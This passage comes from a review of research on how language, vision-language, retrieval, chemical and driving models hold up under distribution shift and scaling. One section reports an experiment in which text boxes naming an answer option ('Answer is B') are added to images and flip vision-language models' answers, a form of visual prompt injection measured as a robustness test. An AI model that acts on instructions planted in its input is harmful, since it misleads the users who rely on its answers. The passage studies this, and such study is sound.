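| The Pile | Llama | 3.32 | 2.75 | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.31 | 4.13 | 3.61 | 4.75 |
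| C4 | Llama | 3.29 | 4.05 | 3.58 | 4.78 |

Training Mamba on the Pile instead of FineWeb-Edu raised its average loss on the test questions by 0.82, from 3.88 to 4.70. Replacing Mamba with Llama changed this loss by 0.16 for models trained on FineWeb-Edu, 0.02 on the Pile and 0.03 on C4.

A low loss on general text did not guarantee a low loss on the questions. The Mamba model trained on the Pile did much worse on the questions than the other Mamba model, although its average loss was slightly lower (3.65 against 3.74) on the three texts that neither had trained on. The table's five-text average also favours the Pile models, but partly because the Pile is one of the five texts.

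More than half of the 0.82 increase comes from one benchmark, MMLU, where the loss was 2.14 after training on FineWeb-Edu and 4.51 after training on the Pile. Most of the rest comes from two sets of school science questions. Educational web pages probably resemble exam questions more than legal documents do, so the increase may be the familiarity effect that the same researchers found in CLIP. On two benchmarks about everyday situations, Mamba did best after training on C4. No collection was best for everything, which was also true of the six sources of captioned images that Nguyen and colleagues compared.

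Model size also affected the loss on the questions. After training on FineWeb-Edu, a Mamba model with 368 million parameters had a loss of 4.18, compared with 3.88 for the one with 421 million. That difference is larger than the one between Mamba and Llama. However, the smaller model also had a higher loss on general text, and across all the checkpoints the smaller and larger models followed the same curve relating the two losses.

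The small difference between architectures may be real for some training texts. Mamba also beat Llama by 0.18 when slightly smaller models were trained on FineWeb-Edu. When the models were trained on C4, Llama did slightly better at one size and Mamba at the other.

### Limits of the comparison

The models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained themselves had at most 420 million parameters. The team also used public models with up to 20 billion, but these did not cover every combination of text, architecture and tokenizer. It used checkpoints from partway through training in place of models trained on less text, the shortcut that Hoffmann and colleagues had criticized. Mayilvahanan's team expected this to matter little because it was comparing losses on two datasets rather than looking for the best model size.

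A more important limit is that the tests were not paired shifts, in which the task stays the same and only the inputs change. ImageNet-V2 changed only the photographs, whereas exam questions differ from web pages in subject, format and purpose. The results therefore show how loss on text relates to loss on tasks, but they are weaker evidence of how changed inputs affect performance on a single task.

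The choice of baseline could also have misled the team, a problem Shi and colleagues had shown with images. The main plots measure every model's ordinary performance by its loss on FineWeb-Edu, even for models trained on other texts. When the team used C4 instead, the training text still had a large effect and architecture a small one.

A model's loss can also improve without its answers becoming more accurate. On one set of difficult science questions, Mamba never did better than guessing, yet its loss followed the curve. A developer who needs correct answers would have to measure accuracy as well as loss.

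Finally, the comparison covers only a few architectures and standard training methods. Some public models lay clearly off the team's curves even though their training text and architecture matched. Unlike the team's models, they use the same parameters to read tokens in and to predict them, but nobody had tested whether this was the cause. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also cite work by Saunshi and colleagues in which adding layers gradually during training changed the task accuracy that models reached at a given loss on text. The evidence is strong that swapping Llama for Mamba matters little for this relationship, but weaker that larger changes in design or training method also matter little.

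### Translation of web pages, news and patents

Machine translation comes closer to a paired shift, because the task stays the same while the kind of text changes. Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, trained English-to-German models on 500,000 to 512 million pairs of sentences. The loss followed

L(D) = α (1/D + C)^p

where D is the number of pairs in millions, C depends on the capacity of the model, and α and p are fitted constants. While 1/D is much larger than C, the amount of data limits the model, and with a p of 0.285 each doubling of the data cuts the loss by about 18%. Once 1/D is much smaller than C, the model's capacity is the limit and more data hardly helps. For one of their transformers, C was 0.057, which puts the change at roughly 18 million pairs.

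The team tested one model design on 14 sets of sentences from sources such as web pages, news, patents and Wikipedia. As the training data grew, loss fell at a similar rate on most of them, so loss on unfamiliar text was almost linearly related to loss on familiar text. More data from the same source therefore helped on patents and news, mostly by making the model better at translation in general.

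Increasing model size may not have quite the same effect as increasing the training data. Bansal and colleagues note that an earlier study of model size found very different trends for test sentences originally written in English and for those translated from German. They saw no such difference when they increased the data, and could not explain why the various test sets behaved so similarly.

Architecture made little difference to the rate of improvement. The team compared three designs with about 300 million parameters: a transformer with separate parts for reading English and writing German, a transformer that does both in one part, and a hybrid that writes with an LSTM, an older network that processes a sequence in order. The same exponent p fitted all three. When the amount of data was what limited performance, the hybrid needed only about 8% more sentence pairs than the two-part transformer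 to reach the same loss. The LSTM might do worse in a different study, since Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs matched transformers on the early tokens of a passage but fell behind on later ones.

Filtering out poor translations also lowered the loss without changing the exponent, so a larger unfiltered collection could make up for the noise. But when another model translated the English sentences from German, the exponent fell from about 0.27 to 0.20, so each doubling of the data cut the loss by 13% instead of 17%. A larger translation model produced better training data but did not restore the exponent.

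### Search engines and unfamiliar queries

In translation, loss on familiar and unfamiliar text improved at similar rates. Liu, de Rijke and colleagues reported that the rates differed for search in *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025). A dense retrieval model turns a query and a passage into vectors and uses their similarity to judge whether the passage answers the query. The team fine-tuned pre-trained language models with 0.5 to 87 million parameters on 30,000 to 480,000 matching query-passage pairs from web searches. They then tested the English models on 18 other search collections and the Chinese models on five, in fields such as medicine and online shopping.

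The loss here measures how well the model picks out the right passage from among 256 random ones. It followed one law for size and one for data:

L(f) = (M / |f|)^μ + δ_f

L(D_train) = (D / |D_train|)^η + δ_D

where |f| is the number of parameters and |D_train| is the number of training pairs. The constants M and D set the scale, the exponents μ and η set how fast the loss falls, and each δ is a floor that the loss cannot go below. Liu and colleagues fitted these laws separately to ordinary searches and to the unfamiliar collections. They concluded that size mattered more for ordinary searches and that data mattered more for robustness.

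Their evidence for the effect of size is stronger than their evidence for the effect of data. They also fitted a formula that combines the two, with a measure of robustness that averages the results on unfamiliar collections and on deliberately altered passages. Its exponents imply the following reductions in the part of the loss above the floor:

| Change | Ordinary searches | Robustness measure |
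|---|---|---|
| Twice as many parameters, with unlimited data | 23% | 7% |
| Twice as many training pairs, with unlimited size | 53% | 42% |

Increasing model size improves robustness much less than ordinary search here, as the team says. But more data also improves ordinary search more than robustness, which contradicts the other half of the team's conclusion. The altered passages may explain the discrepancy, since the separate laws for unfamiliar collections exclude them. Both fits imply that a developer who wants a more robust search model should look for more training pairs before adding parameters.

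Every model in this study had already learned from a large amount of general text, and the only data that varied was the number of search examples, so "data" also means something different here than in the Chinchilla formula. Liu and colleagues estimate that improving a 7-billion-parameter model by 10% on both measures would take 175 billion parameters and ten times as much data, but this extrapolates far beyond the 87 million parameters they tested.

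### Chemical language models

A chemical language model reads molecules written as strings of characters for atoms and bonds. It learns by filling in hidden characters, and chemists then train it further to predict properties such as whether a molecule acts against HIV. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) trained such models with 60,000 to 204 million parameters on 0.7 to 42.4 billion tokens and tested them on 36 properties.

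More parameters, more data and longer training all lowered the loss on hidden characters, and this improvement carried over from molecules like those in the training data to the new molecules in the 36 tests. Predictions of the molecules' properties improved much less reliably. Larger models tended to do better, but more data helped only up to about 2.7 billion tokens, and results were flat or worse at 5.3 billion.

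However, the data experiment used a model with only 4.9 million parameters. At 2.7 billion tokens, it had more than 500 different tokens per parameter, far above the ratio of 20 for ordinary language models. That ratio may not apply to molecules, but a larger model might well have continued to benefit from more data.

Longer pre-training could make predictions worse. When Sagawa and Kojima kept the pre-trained model frozen and trained only a linear layer on its outputs, a lower pre-training loss was associated with worse predictions on 26 of the 36 tasks. Average performance peaked before the model had finished its first pass through the training data. Adjusting the whole model for each task mostly avoided the decline, but the gains still levelled off early. Sagawa and Kojima suggest that long training makes the model too specialized in filling in characters. Two proposed replacements for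 pre-training loss did not predict the results reliably either, so Sagawa and Kojima recommend testing candidate models on a small sample of the intended task.

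## Language models of several sizes given altered questions

In 2026, several teams gave trained language models the same questions twice, once as usual and once with a change that left the correct answer the same. Larger models were less affected by irrelevant text in a prompt, but they were often more likely to change their answers when someone wrote text on an image.

### Why compare models from one family

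Models of the same size can differ a great deal in robustness. A tokenizer normally splits a word in one fixed way, but a model's vocabulary also contains shorter tokens that spell the same word. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) gave three models questions in 27 languages, leaving the text unchanged but splitting it into tokens either at random or by single characters. The table shows averages over six tests.

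| Model | Parameters | Score with the usual split | Relative loss, random split | Relative loss, single characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 63.9 | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 64.7 | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3 | 12 billion | 74.4 | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama and Qwen are the same size and have almost the same ordinary score, but randomly splitting the text lowers Llama's score by twice as much as Qwen's. Qwen is also nearly as robust as Gemma with a third fewer parameters, so Gemma's size may not explain why it is more robust than Llama. Familiarity with such splits seems to matter too. When Ghosh and Jyothi trained models further on English text split in varied ways, the models became more robust in other languages as well.

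Models from one family usually share a developer, a tokenizer, a general design and much of their training data, so comparing them comes closer to isolating size. It still leaves three other possible causes:

- The amount of training text per parameter. If a developer trains every model on 10 trillion tokens, a model with 1 billion parameters gets 10,000 tokens per parameter and one with 32 billion gets about 300.
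- Distillation. Developers often distil small models from a large one, which may pass on some of its robustness.
- Later training. After pre-training, developers teach models to follow instructions and to reason, and they may do this differently for each size.

### Irrelevant material in the prompt

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,766 questions from eleven existing tests, covering reasoning, answering from documents, using software tools, and social bias and similar behaviour. Each model answered every question on its own and then again with one of three kinds of distracting text in front of it: a random document, a random chat, or a text that looked relevant but didn't help. The added text was usually more than 12,000 tokens long. The team removed any AI-written misleading text that gave away or changed the answer.

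All seven models in the main comparison did worse with distractors. The misleading texts lowered the average score of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 77.8 to 48.0 and that of gpt-oss-120b from 72.0 to 50.2. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had the largest relative drop, 81%.

The 81% drop is partly due to the team's use of the harmonic mean, which gives great weight to the lowest scores. This model scored only 0.8 on one of the tool tests. The ordinary average of the same eleven scores falls by 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8. The choice of average affects comparisons between model sizes because small models are more likely to have a score near zero.

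Lee and colleagues tested six Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. All three kinds of distractor generally reduced the larger models' performance less. Most of the improvement came between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models had nearly identical results.

Another experiment by the same team shows how much later training can matter when size is fixed. The team used several methods to train a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on a new collection of examples with distractors. The scores below are for questions with misleading texts.

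| Further training of the 4-billion-parameter model | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| Imitating model answers | 16.7 |
| Rewards for correct final answers | 31.5 |
| The same, plus rewards for picking out the useful information | 33.4 |

A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them used for each token, scored 41.6 without further training. The best training method therefore closed about half the gap between the two models, while the worst widened it. If Qwen's developers trained their 4- and 8-billion-parameter models differently, that alone could have caused some of the jump between them.

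Longer reasoning did not help either. Lee and colleagues generated five answers to each question and sorted them by length. When the prompt contained misleading texts, the longer answers were less accurate on every test examined. Harder questions can't explain this, because the study compared answers to the same question. But the length may not have caused the errors, since a model may write more after its reasoning has gone wrong.

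### Text written on images

Larger models did not have this advantage in Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*. The team tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on the multiple-choice questions of a benchmark called SEED-Bench. It shifted, cropped, rescaled or rotated the images, or added a box with text such as "Answer is B". The main measure was the flip rate:

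flip rate = altered images on which the model's answer changes / all altered images

A flip is any change of answer, including a change from wrong to right. Each model's flip rate in the table is for images with added text. The last column gives the share of images where at least one alteration of any kind changed the answer.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy on original images | Flip rate, added text | Images with any flip |
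|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 2 billion | 61.7% | 19.2% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 4 billion | 65.4% | 27.0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 8 billion | 65.7% | 19.6% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 32 billion | 44.1% | 34.3% | 54.7% |
| Gemma-3 | 4 billion | 47.0% | 20.3% | 47.1% |
| Gemma-3 | 12 billion | 53.0% | 31.6% | 67.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.5 billion | 33.0% | 7.6% | 19.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 7 billion | 55.9% | 8.7% | 25.5% |

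No larger model had a lower flip rate than the smallest one in its family, but the rate did not rise steadily with size. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model was four points more accurate than the smallest but changed its answers about as often. On MMMU, a harder benchmark of college-level questions, every larger Qwen model was less robust than the smallest.

The result for the largest Qwen model is hard to interpret. Wani and colleagues compared the probabilities each model gave to the answer options, rather than having it write out an answer. By this method, the 32-billion-parameter model was far less accurate than the smaller Qwen models, which suggests that the method suited it badly. The team does not rely on this model for its conclusion.

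### Right answers lost and wrong answers corrected

These differences could be partly arithmetic, because a model that guesses has few right answers to lose. Let a be a model's accuracy on the original images and p the share of its right answers that an alteration turns wrong. Let q be the share of its wrong answers that become right, and r the share that change to a different wrong answer. Then

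flip rate = a·p + (1 − a)(q + r)

change in accuracy = (1 − a)·q − a·p

If p stays the same, a more accurate model loses more right answers. But it also has fewer wrong answers that can change, so its flip rate could be higher or lower. Wani and colleagues published the necessary counts for the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table gives them as shares of all altered images, with the third column calculated from the overall flip rate.

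| Alteration | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted image | 2.5% | 2.2% | 1.5% | −0.3 points |
| Rotated image | 5.6% | 3.8% | 2.9% | −1.8 points |
| Added text | 6.6% | 8.4% | 4.2% | +1.9 points |

Added text changed 19% of the answers yet raised accuracy because of how the test was designed. The text always named an option the model had not chosen, so it named a wrong option whenever the original answer was right, but sometimes named the correct option when the original answer was wrong. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed most of the instability.

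The 4-billion-parameter model's higher accuracy does not explain why it had a higher flip rate than the smallest model. Added text changed about 11% of the smallest model's right answers and 33% of its wrong ones. If the 4-billion-parameter model had changed its answers at those rates, its flip rate would have been about 18%, slightly below the smallest model's, because more of its answers were right. Its actual rate was 27%. Wani and colleagues report that larger models generally changed more answers both from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

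The smallest LLaVA model has an accuracy of 33%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model that always chose the first option would never change its answer, but it would not be robust. The smallest model's low flip rate is therefore poor evidence that small models are more stable.

The content of the text affected answers more than the box around it. In the smallest Qwen model, text naming an answer changed 19.2% of the model's answers, while random characters changed 6.4% and an empty box changed 4.3%. Wani and colleagues conclude that the model treats the text as an instruction. They suggest that larger models have sharper but more fragile boundaries between answers. A simpler possible explanation is that larger models read text in images better and are more likely to act on it.

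This could also help reconcile the results with those of Lee and colleagues. Larger models may be better at identifying irrelevant documents and ignoring them. A label that gives an answer is directly relevant, however, so the model has to assess whether the label is reliable. The measures also differ, since Lee and colleagues recorded lost accuracy and Wani and colleagues counted every changed answer.

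### A theory of size and tolerable shift

Some theory predicts that larger models should tolerate larger shifts. It concerns in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt while its parameters stay the same. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, studied a transformer with a single layer of linear attention. Each task is a hidden list of d numbers, β, and the prompt contains N examples of the form

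y = x · β + noise

After ideal pre-training, the model predicts the next y as if it had estimated β by ridge regression. An opponent may then change which tasks the model meets. The size of this change, ρ, is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. If the average task moves and nothing else changes, ρ is the distance it moves. Zhang and colleagues proved that, with high probability,

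worst-case loss ≤ ordinary loss + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N + a term of order 1/N

where C₁ and C₂ do not depend on ρ, m or N. The number m is the length of the vectors in each attention head and stands for the model's capacity. Suppose a developer can accept an additional loss of ε and the term with m is the largest. The bound then guarantees acceptable results as long as

ρ ≤ (ε / C₁) · √(m / d)

so a model with four times the capacity can tolerate a shift twice as large.

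This square-root law holds only up to a point, because the term with ρ² does not contain m. For a fixed number of examples, that term eventually dominates, and more capacity no longer raises the guaranteed tolerance much. Raising it further then requires more examples in the prompt. The result is also an upper bound on the loss, so it does not show that small models actually do worse. The ridge regression formula does not contain m, so two ideally trained models of different capacity would make the same predictions.

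It is also unclear how to apply the law to a family such as Qwen3. Developers often enlarge a transformer by adding heads and layers while keeping the length of the vectors in each head the same. In that case m stays constant as the number of parameters grows.

Zhang and colleagues tested the law on artificial regression tasks with five values of m from 4 to 1,024. They deliberately broke some of the theory's assumptions, for example by using noise with more extreme values. The tolerable shift grew in proportion to m^0.453, close to the predicted m^0.5, so quadrupling m multiplied the tolerable shift by about 1.9 instead of 2.

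The study also examined 21 language models from five families, with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters. It describes the results as qualitative evidence consistent with the theory, which is much weaker evidence than a test of the square-root law would provide. The predicted pattern could appear only in models able to learn from examples in their prompts.

### Needing fewer examples is not the same as being robust

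Large models usually need fewer labelled examples to learn a task. This might make them more robust, because they have less opportunity to pick up the peculiarities of one dataset. Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* with 14 datasets and three tasks: judging whether a review is positive, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and finding the answer to a question in a passage.

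The team fine-tuned five sizes of BERT, from 2 layers to 24, on different amounts of data. It then compared the models' robustness at equal accuracy on familiar data, a measure called effective robustness. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach the same accuracy on all three tasks, but their average robustness was substantially higher only for reviews and hardly changed for the other two.

Even for reviews, the benefit of size depended on the shift. When models trained on single sentences had to judge whole paragraphs, the larger ones had lower effective robustness. They did better on sentences but no better on paragraphs, so they fell below the trend.

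Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the amount of pre-training text from 10 million to 1 billion tokens. More text reduced the number of labelled examples needed on every task, but it improved average robustness only for reviews and sentence pairs. A larger or better pre-trained model can therefore need fewer labelled examples without being more robust.

### How quickly these results go out of date

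BERT differs greatly from current models, and even recent tests often use old models. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 published comparisons of language models and found that the median model was 474 days old when the results appeared online. Of the comparisons published in 2026, 69% tested models that were at least a year old.

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited claims on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend to the size of each effect. They called a claim expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained by the end of September 2026. By this standard, 44% of the claims had expired, another 34% had weakened, 16% had persisted and 6% had become stronger.

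The expired claims were mostly about things that models could not yet do, such as counting letters or finding a fact in the middle of a long prompt. The losses that Lee and colleagues measured with long distractors look similar, so newer models may well have smaller losses. Other effects had weakened but not disappeared. One was susceptibility to instructions hidden in a model's input, which may be a better guide to the results with text on images.

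Widely cited claims are not a random sample, so the 44% is not a forecast for any particular finding. Queen and Zou also tracked how effects changed with a model's release date, whereas the studies of Qwen and Gemma compared sizes within a family. The models in a new family could all lose less accuracy to distractors while the larger ones kept their advantage. The pattern across sizes could also change, for example if a developer used a better post-training method only on its small models.

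## Driving models tested in unfamiliar conditions

A driving model's steering determines what its camera records next, so a small error can take the car somewhere that no driver went in the training data. Researchers therefore distinguish closed-loop tests, in which the model controls a real or simulated vehicle, from open-loop tests, which only compare its predictions with recorded driving.

### One, two or three changed conditions

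Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, ran closed-loop tests of driving models in VISTA, a simulator that turns recordings of real drives into images that respond to the model's steering. They described each environment by five factors: rural or urban setting, season, weather, time of day, and whether the other road users were cars or animals. Their main training set consisted of 14 rural drives among cars on dry summer days. They tested the models in 15 environments that differed from these training conditions in one, two or three factors. Each episode lasted 200 steps, or 6.7 seconds at 30 steps per second, and the model succeeded if it reached the end without a failure such as leaving the road.

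The table shows success rates in unfamiliar conditions. In the last three models, a frozen pre-trained encoder processes each image, and a small transformer learns to drive from the encoder's output.

| Model | One change | Two changes | Three changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 40.9% | 40.7% | 39.2% | 40.4% |
| Vision transformer | 63.3% | 56.3% | 49.4% | 57.2% |
| Transformer with frozen DINO | 86.2% | 81.9% | 85.3% | 84.0% |
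| Transformer with frozen CLIP | 86.9% | 84.8% | 89.2% | 86.4% |
| Transformer with frozen BLIP-2 | 89.0% | 87.6% | 89.8% | 88.5% |

A fully connected network (a multilayer perceptron) averaged 36.9%. The vision transformer beat the convolutional network by almost 17 points, although Mallak and Maalouf describe the two as similar in size and both completed every episode in familiar conditions. Most of the matched comparisons on photographs found a much smaller effect of architecture. However, because both networks had perfect scores before the shift, one may already have driven better without the test detecting it, so it is impossible to say how much of the gap is effective robustness.

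The models with frozen encoders did better with three changes than with two, but each column averages different environments, so this does not show that a third change helps. BLIP-2, for example, succeeded in 63.6% of episodes in urban daytime driving among animals, which is in the two-change group. It succeeded in 98.7% on a snowy rural road with animals, which is one of only three environments in the three-change group.

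Averaged over the models, moving from rural to urban roads lowered the success rate by about 31%, as did moving from day to night. Replacing cars with animals lowered it by 10%, and rain by 7%. These effects do not simply add up when changes are combined. For example, the BLIP-2 model succeeded in 60.6% of city episodes by day but 84.8% at night. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting makes edges easier to see. However, the simulator replays particular roads, so the daytime recordings may contain harder roads.

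Giving the transformer 16 consecutive frames instead of one lowered its average from 57.2% to 49.2%. Mallak and Maalouf note that this version coped well with the first change, with its success rate falling only from 61.0% to 60.5%. But that small drop is weak evidence of robustness, because the model already failed 39% of episodes in familiar conditions.

### Five drives or fourteen

A transformer trained on 5 summer drives averaged 52.4%, and one trained on 14 summer drives averaged 57.2%, so the nine additional drives added 4.8 points. In the paper's abstract, a gain of 11.8 points is attributed to the increase from 5 to 14 drives, but that figure compares the 14-drive summer model with one trained on 5 spring drives (45.4%). The other 7.0 points are the difference between training on 5 spring drives and training on 5 summer drives.

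The content of the training drives seems to have mattered at least as much as their number. A model trained on a single autumn drive averaged 51.5%, better than the model trained on 5 spring drives. But comparisons between seasons are rough, because each model's average covers the environments that were unfamiliar to that model. The same problem affects the paper's finding that training on snowy winter drives protects best against a single change (98.0%, compared with 65.5% for summer drives). The environments one change away from a snowy winter differ from those one change away from a dry summer, and they may be easier.

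Mallak and Maalouf also tested the effect of more varied training data on the BLIP-2 model. Adding rural night drives to the rural day drives raised its success in the city by day, its weakest result, from 60.6% to 70.1%, while success in the original conditions fell from 100% to 98.3%. Elsewhere the results were mixed. Averaging the published figures for the twelve environments unfamiliar to both versions of the model gives 90.5% for the version trained only on day drives and 90.1% for the one trained on both.

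Adding urban day drives as a third training environment helped more. Success in the city rose from 63.6% to 87.5% with animals and from 80.7% to 93.1% in rain, and success in the original conditions was 98.9%. Average success across the 12 environments unfamiliar to both this version and the original rose from 90.8% to 93.8%. Training in several environments can also mean training on more drives in total, so these results do not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

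### More places or more hours

In *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments*, Suomela, Takahata and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of training locations and hours per location by training 21 models on different combinations of the two. The training data came from small delivery-style robots that people steered over the internet along pavements in 35 countries. The team tested the models on real robots along routes in China, Kenya, Mauritius and Botswana, and excluded training data from within 95 km of any route. The experiments covered 125 km of autonomous driving in total.

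With the total fixed at 128 hours, the failure rate followed

failure rate ∝ (number of locations)^(−0.229)

so doubling the number of locations cut failures by about 15%, and sixteen times as many locations would roughly halve them. Collecting more hours at the same locations made almost no difference. The benefit appeared to level off by about 2 hours per location, whereas the benefit of new locations showed no sign of levelling off at 64. For a developer with a fixed collection budget, this is a strong argument for moving the robots often.

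A model trained on 3,600 hours of data from 153 other locations also did better than models trained on 25 hours from the test location. It needed 0.86 human interventions per 100 metres, compared with 1.86 for the local models and 0.67 for a model trained on both kinds of data. It was still far from reliable, and the test covered only four sites. Some training locations were also more useful than others. Models trained on one set of eight locations spun in circles in Kenya, but this stopped when the team added more locations.

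Earlier experiments with robot arms had similar results. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 40,000 human demonstrations of tasks such as pouring water. Performance in new surroundings with new objects improved steadily as the training data covered more surroundings and objects, but collecting more than about 50 demonstrations for each combination of surroundings and object brought little further improvement. With 32 combinations and 50 demonstrations of each, the robots succeeded about 90% of the time.

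Experiments with simulated robots have since extended this result to a larger scale. *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026) kept the number of demonstrations at 1,000 while increasing the number of simulated worlds from 10 to 1,000, and success in unseen scenes kept rising. The kind of variety also matters. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), robots practised eight tasks with either varied scenes or varied objects. Varying the scene gave a 6.6-point advantage in unseen scenes, and varying the object gave a 9.4-point advantage with unseen objects.

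Driving studies also find that the choice of training data matters, although they isolate its effect less well. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites earlier work by Zheng and colleagues in which adding rare scenarios helped more than adding random ones. In *DriveZero* (2026), adding simulated unfamiliar situations to the training data lowered the score on the easier stage of a driving test by 1.8 points but raised the score on the harder stage by 8.3 points. The drop on the easier stage resembles the small loss in familiar conditions that Mallak and Maalouf found.

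The best source of training data can also change as the dataset grows. *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) found that recordings from Boston and Singapore helped most when a developer could add fewer than 500 clips, but that recordings from Pittsburgh became more valuable when the developer could add more.

### The running time of a frozen encoder

In Mallak and Maalouf's study, frozen encoders raised success in unfamiliar conditions far more than additional drives did, but they also slowed each decision. The last column shows how far a car travels at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) while the model computes one decision.

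| Model | Average success under shift | Time per decision | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 40.4% | about 7 ms | 0.1 m |
| Vision transformer | 57.2% | 17 ms | 0.2 m |
| With frozen DINO | 84.0% | about 40 ms | 0.6 m |
| With frozen CLIP | 86.4% | about 67 ms | 0.9 m |
| With frozen BLIP-2 | 88.5% | 2,355 ms | 32.7 m |

DINO raises the plain transformer's success by about 27 points, but the car travels an extra third of a metre before reacting. A developer might well accept that trade-off. BLIP-2 scores 2 points higher than CLIP but takes 35 times as long, so a car using it would travel almost 33 metres before starting to brake for a pedestrian.

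The success rates do not account for this processing time. An episode represents 6.7 seconds of driving, in which BLIP-2 could make fewer than three decisions in real time, so the simulator must wait for its answer at each step. With a camera that takes 30 pictures a second, or one every 33 ms, the DINO and CLIP versions would also have to skip some. The researchers used a cluster of data-centre processors, and a car's computer may well be slower. Slow vehicles can tolerate longer delays. The pavement robots of Suomela and colleagues received their commands over the internet, with a delay of up to a second.

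The encoders bring many more parameters as well as pre-training, so the experiment does not show which of the two caused the gain. Pre-training also does not guarantee robustness. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven driving models in another simulator, CARLA, on 100 pairs of routes that were identical except for one unfamiliar element, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. Success rates fell by an average of 22.8% relative to the familiar routes. SimLingo, which is built on a pre-trained vision-language model, fell from 79.3% to 55.0%, while TransFuser++, which combines a camera with a laser scanner, fell from 78.5% to 61.1%.

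Most of the changes that Mallak and Maalouf made affect how a road looks but not what the driver has to do. *Fail2Drive* also includes changes that require an unfamiliar manoeuvre, such as stopping and waiting at a completely blocked road. Models lost 54% of their combined driving score on these, but only about 7% when they had to brake for something that looked unfamiliar. A better image encoder can't fix this problem, because PlanT 2.0 receives the exact position of every object from the simulator and has no need to recognise anything, yet its success rate still fell from 85.0% to 58.0%. It relied on traffic cones, a spurious feature, and went around roadworks every time when cones marked them but never when only the warning sign remained. A hand-written program with the same kind of access to the simulator completed 95.3% of the changed routes, so the tasks were possible.

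Keeping the encoder frozen can also fail. In the water-pouring task, Lin and colleagues' robot scored 0.90 out of 1 when they trained its pre-trained encoder, DINOv2, further on the demonstrations, and 0.00 when they froze it. With an encoder of the same design but no pre-training, the robot scored 0.03. Pouring requires the robot to line up a bottle with a mug, and the frozen encoder may not have represented positions precisely enough for that, whereas staying on a road for seven seconds tolerates larger errors. Larger encoders also helped, raising the score from 0.66 with a small encoder to 0.81 and 0.90. Enlarging the part that chooses the robot's movements did not help.

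### When more driving data stops helping

A larger model can also need less driving data to reach the same accuracy. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 16 to 8,192 hours of recordings from the chip maker NVIDIA and tested them on recordings from other regions. A model with 31.5 million parameters predicted the driver's path as accurately after about 3,000 hours as one with 18.4 million did after 8,192, using 63% less data. The team estimated that the smaller model would need 4,000 more hours to reduce its error by another 1%, and 273,000 for a 5% reduction.

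These results were open-loop, meaning that the models' predictions did not control the car. When the models steered a simulated car on two stretches of motorway, the distance between failures levelled off at about 1 km after 256 hours of training data. Neither altering the training images nor enlarging the part of the network that plans the path helped. The team attributes this partly to the models changing their own inputs by drifting into positions that human drivers avoid. Thousands more hours of good driving contain few examples of how to recover from these positions, so the team suggests adding recordings of corrections.

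In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) found that whether performance plateaus as training data grows depends on the model's design. They compared two planners in CARLA. One predicts a single path, which can be a poor compromise when a driver could reasonably pass an obstacle on either side. The other uses diffusion to pick one path from the range of plausible ones. The single-path planner was slightly better with little data, but its progress slowed after about 8,000 training scenes, while the diffusion planner kept improving up to the largest training set.

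Suomela and colleagues found the opposite on pavements, where a simple network that predicted one action did slightly better than the diffusion models. The demonstrations may explain the conflicting results. A computer program drove the cars in CARLA, whereas amateurs drove the pavement robots, which had poor sensors, and a model that can represent many kinds of behaviour can also learn the drivers' mistakes. The designs performed similarly in the pavement study, which suggests that the transformer's 17-point lead in VISTA may not carry over to other vehicles.

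Changing how a model maps its surroundings had a larger effect. Holtz and colleagues' model converts its camera images into a map with 10,000 cells. When they removed the edges of the map and merged the remaining cells into 375, success rose from 36.4% to 57.4%, although the open-loop error barely changed. With the full map, the planner paid attention to distant and irrelevant places, probably because it had memorised landmarks from the training routes. Merging the cells further, into 240, reduced success to 40.9%.

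### Compressed models

Cars and robots have limited memory and power, so developers often compress a trained model before installing it. Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16 or 32. Pruning removes some parameters. Developers usually check the compressed model with ordinary tests, which can miss drops in performance that appear only in unfamiliar conditions.

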